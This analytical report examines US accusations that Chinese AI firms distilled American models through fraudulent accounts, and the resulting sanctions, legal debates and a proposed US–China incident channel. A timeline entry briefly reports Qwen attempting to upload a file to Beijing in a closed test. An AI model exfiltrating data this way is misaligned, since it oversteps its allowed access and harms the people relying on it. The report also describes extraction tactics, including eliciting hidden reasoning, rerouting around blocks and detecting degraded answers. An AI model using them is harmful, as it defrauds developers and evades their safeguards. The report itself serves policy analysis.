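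Agencies can ask for an exception if, for example, removing DeepSeek would stop essential work. The secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The order does not apply to national security systems, which come under separate authorities, or to private companies or the public.

### From company accusations to a White House memo

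US AI companies complained about copying before the government did. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House of Representatives' committee on China that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil US models through "new, obfuscated methods", according to Defense One (2026). On 23 February Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

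MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had only about 150,000, or less than 1%. But a small number of well-chosen exchanges can be valuable. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, which a developer can use directly as training material. According to its paper on R1, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one training stage, so 150,000 good ones could make a difference.

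DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek did this to teach its models to steer conversations away from censored topics. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but few would run millions of requests through false accounts.

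The White House took up the complaint two months later, on 23 April. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to an Associated Press report carried by WYSU (2026). The memo named no companies. Kratsios promised to share information with US developers, help them improve their defences and "explore a range of measures" to hold the distillers accountable.

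The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the White House plan would frighten Chinese developers.

American antitrust law was one obstacle to the plan. If Anthropic closes a suspicious account, the owner can try OpenAI instead, so the companies would benefit from sharing what they know. But their lawyers worry that doing so could break the law. Just Security suggests that the government issue guidance like its 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which assured companies that antitrust law need not prevent them from sharing information about threats.

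### What the joint advisory adds

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the accusation much more specific. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu and the Shanghai developer StepFun had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They did not say that Beijing had ordered the campaigns.

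The advisory contains information that no single US company could learn from its own records. It covers the models of four developers and describes Chinese systems that automatically try another route when one is blocked, as well as tests that Chinese companies use to detect whether a US developer has deliberately made its models' answers worse. The agencies do not explain how they know this. They may have combined several companies' records, or had sources inside the Chinese companies or the proxy services they used.

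The agencies also do not publish their evidence. For each Chinese company, they list the US models it allegedly used and the abilities it wanted, but they provide no account records, sample prompts or explanation of how they identified the company. Readers have to trust the agencies, and some details in the lists make that harder.

The agencies list 12 US models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025 and so could have contributed only to the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek published later. It also includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, both after the period the agencies give.

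The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one list. Given the dates, most of the list cannot explain how DeepSeek built the original R1, though the company may still have used distillation.

Moonshot's list has different problems. It includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI licensed for almost any use, so Moonshot could have trained on its answers without using a false account or breaching OpenAI's terms. The list also counts one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. The more serious allegation is that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

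### How much do Chinese developers depend on distillation?

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The scale shows that the companies found the answers useful, but it does not show how good their models would have been without them. Just Security's article, which argues for sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular company.

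The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained by distillation. DeepSeek had already said that the figure covered only the final training run. If the agencies are right, people who read that disclosure still underestimated how much DeepSeek relied on other companies' spending.

The effect of making distillation harder is a better measure of dependence. Reuters reported in November that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was late (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). One unnamed person familiar with the matter said this was partly because US companies had improved their safeguards against distillation. If so, Zhipu had been relying to some extent on answers from American models. Reuters also reported that a shortage of computing power, which distillation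 alone would not solve, could delay the model further.

In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Brookings researcher Kyle Chan expects safeguards against distillation to slow smaller updates soon, and limits on computing power to delay the next generation of models. This is because pretraining, which gives a model its basic abilities, needs enormous computing power. Distillation, which uses answers from another model, helps most in post-training, when developers improve how the model handles particular tasks.

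The safeguards could also harm legitimate customers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the agencies told US developers to look for accounts that run nonstop and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. They suggested giving suspected distillers less detailed reasoning or a weaker model, without telling them. A business that runs coding agents overnight might look much like a distiller. If a developer wrongly suspected it, the business would get worse answers than it was paying for and have no way of knowing why.

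### OpenAI's later allegations

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic alleged that some Chinese companies had sent it their own customers' conversations while distilling Claude, an allegation that combined the two US complaints. On 30 September, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning. It linked part of this activity to people associated with Moonshot (VOA).

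OpenAI's wording does not make clear whether those people were working for Moonshot at the time. Its report still strengthens the case somewhat, because a second company had noticed similar behaviour on its own systems. The report is not fully independent evidence, since Anthropic has been sharing technical signs of distillation with other US developers, and OpenAI could have used these to identify the accounts.

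Further allegations came in October, this time about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. They rest on unnamed sources, so they are weaker evidence than OpenAI's own report, for which the company can at least be held responsible.

### The replies

China's foreign ministry and its embassy in Washington have rejected the accusations. The embassy called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported, and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. By August, Beijing was accusing the United States of "AI hegemonism" (SiliconANGLE (2026)). In September, China's Commerce Ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American developers also use.

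The US agencies accept that distillation can be legitimate. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* points out that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. But the US complaint is about forbidden distillation through disguised accounts, and China's published replies mostly do not address whether the companies used such accounts.

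Moonshot has given a narrower denial. In July, it told China's National Business Daily that Kimi K3's improvements came from original changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. A developer can improve its architecture and also train on another model's answers, so evidence of good engineering would not settle whether Moonshot had used Claude. Moonshot made the denial before the joint advisory and OpenAI's report, and it did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the matter in November.

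Critics say US companies benefit commercially from the accusations, which may scare customers away from cheaper Chinese models. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) treats the campaign against distillation as an attempt to turn a widely accepted technique into a national security threat. US developers are also in an awkward position because writers, artists and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes.

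Supporters of the crackdown are concerned about more than lost sales. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that distillation could especially help China as AI begins to speed up AI research (CNAS (2026)). These are reasons to worry about how the copied abilities might be used, but they do not make the copying illegal.

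### Is it theft?

Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers. A customer who does so breaks a contract, which is not normally a crime, but Anthropic can close the account or sue for damages. Suing would be difficult because the account holder may be a proxy service using a false name, and a US company would struggle to collect damages from a company in China.

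Whether distillation is also theft depends on what the distiller took. A company that distills Claude collects its answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Customers pay for those answers, and Anthropic's terms generally give them the rights to the text. US copyright law also does not protect machine-produced text that has no human author, so a developer would have difficulty claiming that a Chinese company had stolen the answers themselves.

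A trade secret claim has a better chance. US law forbids obtaining a business secret by deception but allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made. A Chinese developer could argue that it had only studied answers sold to the public. But a US appeals court held in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) that collecting very large numbers of publicly available insurance quotes could amount to stealing the secret database behind them, because together the quotes could reproduce valuable information that the owner had protected.

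The legal case is stronger when the distiller extracts a model's hidden reasoning, because US developers deliberately keep it from customers. The distiller's use of false identities would help show deception. A court would still have to decide whether millions of answers reveal a secret or only help another developer train a model with similar abilities.

Using stolen payment cards and API keys is a crime, however courts rule on distillation. But the direct victims are the owners of the cards and keys, and the proxy operators may have stolen them without the Chinese developer's knowledge, so prosecutors would need evidence that the developer was involved.

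Convicting Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, required more proof than has been made public about the distillation allegations. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco found him guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors could identify the person, the documents and the uploads, and his lawyers could challenge the evidence in front of a jury. To prove espionage, prosecutors also had to show that he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. The distillation allegations concern answers that the US companies' own models gave. Most of the evidence for them is private, and the agencies say only that Beijing was probably aware.

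### Threats, and what has become of them

The US government can punish a foreign company without a conviction. It can add the company to the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, if it has specific reasons to believe that the company threatens US security or foreign policy. The president can also use emergency economic powers to block a foreign company's property and payments.

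| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on DeepSeek in civilian federal agencies | In force |
| Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List | A government panel approved it, but the administration held off |
| Sanctions for distillation | Threatened, but not imposed |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | A House committee approved it in April; it had not become law |
| Public disclosure of Chinese AI use | Under discussion, with no formal rule proposed |
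| Licences for overseas data centres serving Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on 21 July, four days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day he wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft (Güldoğan, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*, 2026). His wording implies that some distillation is not theft, but he did not explain how to distinguish the two.

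Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had already delayed adding DeepSeek to the Entity List to avoid friction with Beijing. The delay also covered the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies, all of which a panel of several agencies had approved for listing. In November the administration did add Megaspeed and six affiliates, but over concerns that they were diverting advanced chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

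Adding a Chinese developer to the Entity List would probably limit US access to its models less than Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggests. The article describes a designation as a way to cut off access, but the list restricts what Americans can send to a company, not their use of weights it has already published. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, after the US government accused the company of helping to modernise China's military, and it has continued to release GLM models that US companies host. Sanctions that blocked payments and licensing deals would do much more damage, but would also hurt American firms that have built products on Chinese models.

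The bill in Congress would require the government to investigate which foreign companies are extracting US models, publish a list of them and consider adding them to the Entity List. The president could impose sanctions but would not have to. Just Security considers this discretion useful for bargaining, since the president could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped extracting models. It also values the required investigation, because it could show how much each company depends on distillation. The joint advisory later made a claim about that dependence but did not publish the evidence. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still considering in early December.

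The rule on overseas data centres has had more practical effect so far, though it concerns access to advanced chips, not leaks or distillation. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to keep doing so. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad, and one person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Kimi K4 could be delayed until around mid-2027. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*.

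### Should companies have to say that they use Chinese AI?

On 18 November Reuters reported, citing three unnamed people, that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. Officials hoped disclosure would discourage use of the models without angering Beijing and the industry as a ban would. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule.

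The plan would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Two Republican House committee chairs had already written to Airbnb as part of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI. They also wrote to the delivery company DoorDash, which uses Kimi for some internal tasks, and to Anysphere, which built a model for its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi.

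Airbnb replied that it uses only a few Chinese models, all open, and runs them through approved US providers. If that is right, its customers' messages need not reach Alibaba. But customers could not tell from a notice that Airbnb "uses Chinese AI" whether it sends their messages to Alibaba's servers. A notice naming the company that runs the model and the country where that company stores prompts would be much more useful to someone worried about their data.

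John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China and supports disclosure, argues that risks remain even when a US company runs a Chinese model on its own machines. The Qwen3.8 tests give his argument some support if the model can reach the internet, but they do not justify treating every such use as a leak. Disclosure would also do little about distillation, which has already happened by the time an American company downloads the model.

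## Do these incidents make the United States and China trust each other less?

Leaks explain very few of the AI measures that the US and Chinese governments have taken since January 2025. The most sensitive of the alleged leaks, in which Chinese users' conversations reached Claude, became public two weeks before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. But the leaks have given both governments new reasons to be suspicious, mainly about what the other country's AI companies can learn from their users.

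Trust here means expecting the other government not to exploit a weakness. Nobody can observe it directly. Officials' words and actions offer some evidence, but rivals often cooperate without trusting each other, and a government can distrust another for years without acting on it.

### How a leak could make two governments more hostile

The argument is that a government learns of a weakness from an incident and adds protections. The other government sees these as hostile and responds with protections of its own.

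Suppose Chinese officials learn that a chatbot company has sent footage filmed outside military sites to a US company. They might stop AI engineers from travelling and limit what companies can share abroad. American officials, seeing only the new restrictions, might conclude that China is hiding a military project and tighten their controls on chips. Chinese officials would then have another reason for secrecy.

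Political scientists call this pattern the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that groups with no authority above them seek power because they fear attack, which makes their neighbours feel less safe and prepare for the worst. This can happen even if nobody wants a conflict. The historian Herbert Butterfield added in *History and Human Relations* (1951) that people feel their own fear vividly but struggle to imagine that the other side is equally afraid of them.

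Robert Jervis concluded in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and outsiders cannot tell which one a state is preparing for. A state that builds fortresses along its border frightens its neighbours less than one that buys tanks.

AI fits both conditions to some extent. The experts in RAND's study thought that stealing AI methods is often easier than protecting them. Outsiders also have trouble judging why a government wants to keep its engineers at home, because it could fear theft or be planning a secret weapons programme. Safety proposals can look hostile too. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reports that some US AI companies have called for slower development, but China has suggested that this could be a way to hold back Chinese AI.

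Many protections against leaks make nobody else less safe, so the comparison fails for them. DeepSeek did not threaten the United States by closing its exposed database. Removing DeepSeek from US government computers costs the company some business but does not make China easier to attack. Both governments would gain if Moonshot stopped relaying its customers' requests to Claude, since Beijing would keep the data in China and Moonshot would have fewer of Claude's answers to train on.

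Herz's argument also assumes that fear is the main problem. The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* describes US limits on chips as a way to keep a technological advantage. If Chinese officials believe those limits are meant to slow China down, they have understood them correctly, and better communication would not remove the disagreement.

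### Did the measures follow the leaks?

If leaks were reducing trust between the two governments, their measures should tend to follow leaks and address the weaknesses those leaks exposed. The table compares the main measures with the leaks that became public in the same period. It dates unannounced measures by the first news report.

| Date | Leak made public | Government measure | Likeliest reason for the measure |
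|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | | US adds Zhipu to the Entity List | Alleged help for China's military |
| 29 January 2025 | DeepSeek's open database | | |
| March 2025 | | China advises AI leaders against visiting the US | Fear of losing people and knowledge |
| 23 April 2026 | | White House promises action on distillation | Copying of US models |
| 27 April 2026 | | China orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus | Foreign ownership of Chinese technology |
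| May 2026 | | China requires some private AI staff to get travel approval | Competition for staff |
| June or July 2026 | | US orders DeepSeek off civilian federal systems | China's power to demand data stored there |
| 31 July 2026 | | China issues new exit rules | Control over technology and the people who know it |
| 10 September 2026 | Alleged relaying of users' conversations to Claude | | |
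| 22 September 2026 | | CAC reportedly investigates DeepSeek and Moonshot | The alleged relaying |
| 16 October 2026 | | China drafts new export controls on AI | The Manus deal, competition and misuse |
| 26 October 2026 | Qwen's attempt to upload a file to Beijing in a closed test | | |
| 16 November 2026 | | US restricts remote access to advanced chips | Keeping computing power from Chinese developers |
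| 18 November 2026 | | US officials reportedly discuss disclosure of Chinese AI use | Discouraging the use of Chinese models |
| 19 November 2026 | Visits to links in prompts sent to MiniMax | | |

Only the CAC's reported inquiry clearly fits the argument's first two steps. It became public 12 days after Anthropic's allegation and concerned the same data. But the officials went to the offices of two Chinese companies, which gave American officials little reason to feel threatened.

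On the US side, the order against DeepSeek comes closest to being a response to a leak, because it is also about data. But it came about a year and a half after Wiz found DeepSeek's open database, and its main reason, that Beijing can demand data stored in China, would apply equally to a company that had never leaked anything.

China's draft export controls appeared five weeks after Anthropic's report but may be unrelated to it. The draft is so broad that officials probably started work on it well before September. It also does not address the relaying of customers' prompts, which China's data laws already covered.

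China introduced the travel approvals before Anthropic made its allegation, and no publicly known case of an engineer giving away secrets explains their timing. China's wish to keep skilled people explains the approvals at least as well as a fear of leaks does.

The argument works better for distillation, where US officials saw a weakness and prepared a response that Beijing took as hostile. On 9 September, just before planned talks between the two presidents, China was still dismissing the American claims (Associated Press, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). But the information was coming out of American companies, so this is weak evidence that leaks from Chinese companies have the same effect.

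Chip controls cause much more friction than leaks do. The United States began its broad restrictions on advanced chips for China in October 2022, more than two years before the first leak in the table. Analysts discussing the November 2026 summit in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and American politics as the main threats to better relations. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule of 16 November, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

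The timeline cannot rule out secret causes. An intelligence agency may know about a theft that never becomes public, and a measure taken in response would then seem unrelated to any leak. The US agencies that accused Chinese developers of distillation in September 2026 said it had been going on since at least late 2024, so officials may have known about some of it long before they acted. Leaks could also reduce trust without leading to any new measure.

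### What an AI company can learn from its users

A company that runs a model can usually read what people send to it. These messages can reveal more than an intercepted document. A spy has to work out what an intercepted document is for, but a person asking a chatbot for help often explains this, along with which problem they cannot solve and when they need the answer.

Anthropic has been unusually open about how valuable this information is, writing in its September report that AI providers will continue to gain knowledge of threats "that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It had searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

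In one case, a researcher used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports for a national research programme involving toxins and viruses. The researcher told Claude to keep some descriptions vague, but Anthropic still learned enough to describe the work in its report, though it did not name the country.

Anthropic says it shares findings with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. After investigating a platform that gave virologists hidden access to Claude, it passed its findings to unnamed government authorities. It also wrote that learning about risky research early could allow policy action or, in the most extreme cases, law enforcement. It has not said that it gave any government the surveillance data from Chengdu or the requests about police software.

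These statements could easily confirm a Chinese security official's worst fears. A US company received data from cameras outside Chinese military sites. It says it learns things governments do not know, and it sometimes shares what it learns. US agencies could also compel it to share more.

Anthropic's knowledge also has a more innocent explanation. A company that wants to stop people from using its model for hacking or biological weapons has to examine suspicious requests, and it would be irresponsible to find a serious danger and tell nobody. But the same records and staff could serve an intelligence agency. Jervis's second condition applies here because an outsider cannot easily tell a safety team from an intelligence operation by what it can read.

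US officials have the same worry about Chinese services, as the order against DeepSeek shows. Neither country's officials have published proof that the other government read prompts obtained this way. Both worries are based on what companies can see and what the law can make them do.

Because Anthropic has been open, Beijing has more to quote about it than Washington has about DeepSeek. This does not show that Anthropic shares more with intelligence agencies, since a company could share a great deal with them and say nothing publicly. A government that used public statements to judge which foreign companies were dangerous would be hardest on those that disclosed most.

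The simplest defence is for officials to avoid the other country's services. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and US agencies are not allowed to use DeepSeek, so in theory each government can protect itself without threatening the other. Relaying requests to a foreign company undermines this defence, because the Chinese police contractors had chosen a Chinese model but their requests allegedly went to a US company.

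### The September summit

American and Chinese officials were already planning to talk about AI when Anthropic made its allegation. Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the White House released its memo on distillation, the US sanctioned Chinese oil refineries, and prosecutors charged a California mayor accused of working for the Chinese government. The visit went ahead (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). Afterwards, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries would set up an official dialogue on AI.

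Two explanations for the talks between the United States and China involve no leak. Both sides had come to see more danger in AI. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, say that Anthropic's limited release of its powerful Mythos model seems to have changed the Trump administration's view of AI risk, and that it also worried Chinese experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, noted that Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to his company's.

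On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met for 12 hours in New York. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the wider economic talks candid and constructive.

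The Information's story about the CAC inquiry appeared two days later, and the presidents met in Washington on 24 September. The White House then published a fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which said that the countries had set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and would hold the next exchange by November. It also said they had agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

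There has been little visible progress since then. On 3 October Bessent said he still planned to propose a notification process, which suggests that the summit had agreed on notification in principle but not on how it would work. In November he said the two countries were establishing a direct channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

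Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions, but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. By early December neither government had announced that the channel was working.

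Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the new US chip rule. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If a spy scandal at a leading AI chip company did not stop the presidents from meeting, a leak of chatbot conversations was unlikely to. They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

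### Could a leak have helped the talks?

Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports that Bessent named the transfer of sensitive data from Kimi to Anthropic as one of the things that "made the Chinese realize that this is a very powerful technology". On this account, the leak brought the governments closer by showing Beijing that it shared a problem with Washington.

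Bessent's claim calls for some caution because he was promoting his own proposal and no Chinese official has publicly said the same. The relaying showed that a company had lost control of its customers' data, which is little evidence of how powerful its model is. China had agreed to a dialogue four months before the allegation, so the leak cannot have started the talks, though it may have strengthened an argument that Chinese safety officials were already making.

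Some writers have also interpreted the CAC inquiry as a sign of goodwill. The idea seems to come from the technology site Gizmodo. In *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, Dellinger (2026) asked in a subheading whether the inquiry was an olive branch before the summit. *Китай начал расследование в отношении DeepSeek и Moonshot AI*, on the Ukrainian site 24tv.ua, then suggested that it could be a gesture to show that China is ready to control its companies. Neither article cited an official who described the inquiry that way.

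The inquiry seems unlikely to have been a gesture to Washington. US officials had complained about distillation, but Stan reported that the CAC was not focusing on Alibaba, the largest alleged distiller. China also had an obvious interest in investigating the possible loss of military and police data. The CAC might still have been pleased for the Americans to hear about the inquiry before the summit, but if it wanted credit, a public announcement would have been clearer than a story from unnamed sources.

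The September agreement shows that leaks and accusations did not prevent cooperation, but it is weaker evidence about trust. Governments want a crisis hotline because they expect to misunderstand each other. Washington and Moscow created theirs after the Cuban Missile Crisis and, according to War on the Rocks, used it dozens of times during the Cold War while remaining enemies.

### What a warning channel would need

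The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident. Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a narrow definition. An AI system must malfunction, behave unexpectedly, or be misused or attacked, and the event must endanger life or property enough to need an urgent, large-scale response.

Almost none of the leaks from Chinese AI companies would meet that test. DeepSeek's open database was serious for the people whose chats it contained, but neither it nor the links that MiniMax opened called for an international emergency response. The relaying might qualify only if someone used one of the leaked passwords to attack an important system. Elmgren and Koh include the theft and uncontrolled spread of a leading model's weights, but no such theft from a Chinese developer is publicly known.

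Bessent similarly wants the channel to provide shared procedures for dealing with AI agents that nobody can control, and with criminals or terrorists who use AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Officials could also use it to explain that an automated system's action was an accident before the other side mistakes it for an attack.

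Each government would then need a contact point that answers calls. China did not answer calls on the existing leaders' hotline after the US bombing of its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. Calls on a separate defence line require 48 hours' notice, and an AI-driven cyberattack might be over by then. Elmgren and Koh therefore recommend using civilian agencies as contact points and holding regular exchanges outside emergencies, so that the people on both ends know each other.

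The proposed US hosts are the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests leading models. The proposed Chinese host is the foreign ministry, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC, which is reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, could then also explain Chinese AI incidents to Washington. Its staff would understand the technical details but would know a good deal that they could not share.

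A contact point can only pass on information it has, and companies do not always notice or report their leaks. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries have poor systems for reporting AI incidents at home, but they argue for starting work on a channel anyway because building one takes time. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a related proposal by Godek and Elmgren, adds a review after each incident, which could show officials what they missed.

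The hardest part of using a warning channel is checking whether a warning is true. Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel voluntary and exclude both intelligence sharing and arguments about who was responsible. These limits make the channel easier to agree on, but the receiving government would have to check a claim with its own evidence. It could do this fairly well for a cyberattack if the warning included the attacker's internet addresses or a copy of the malicious program.

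Leak investigators face a similar problem, because their best evidence is often the secret information. The CAC could hardly send Washington the police records to prove that DeepSeek had relayed them. Investigators could still share some useful facts.

| Question | What a leak inquiry could share | What it would probably withhold |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is it? | The type of data, the dates and a rough number of people affected | The conversations and the names of agencies or people in them |
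| Who is handling it? | The responsible agency and a technical contact | The identities of informants |
| Is the claim true? | Digital fingerprints of the messages, account details or server addresses | Full logs and the methods that detected the leak |

A hash, or digital fingerprint, is a short code calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, but nobody can practically recover a long text they have not seen from its hash. Anthropic could hash the customer messages it received, and the CAC could hash the messages in Moonshot's logs. If thousands of hashes matched, each side would know that the same messages had passed through both companies, without either showing the other a conversation.

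This would not work if Moonshot had deleted its logs or changed the messages before relaying them. Short texts such as passwords would also need extra protection, since a computer can test millions of guesses until one gives the right code. A match would settle the dispute over the facts, but it would also confirm to Beijing exactly which messages a US company holds, which might increase Beijing's fear.

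A warning about leaked passwords, such as those in the relayed requests, would be easier to check. If the US government told the Chinese government which Chinese accounts were exposed, the account owners could change their passwords and search their own login records for intruders without having to trust the Americans. But US intelligence agencies might prefer to say nothing and keep a possible way into the accounts.
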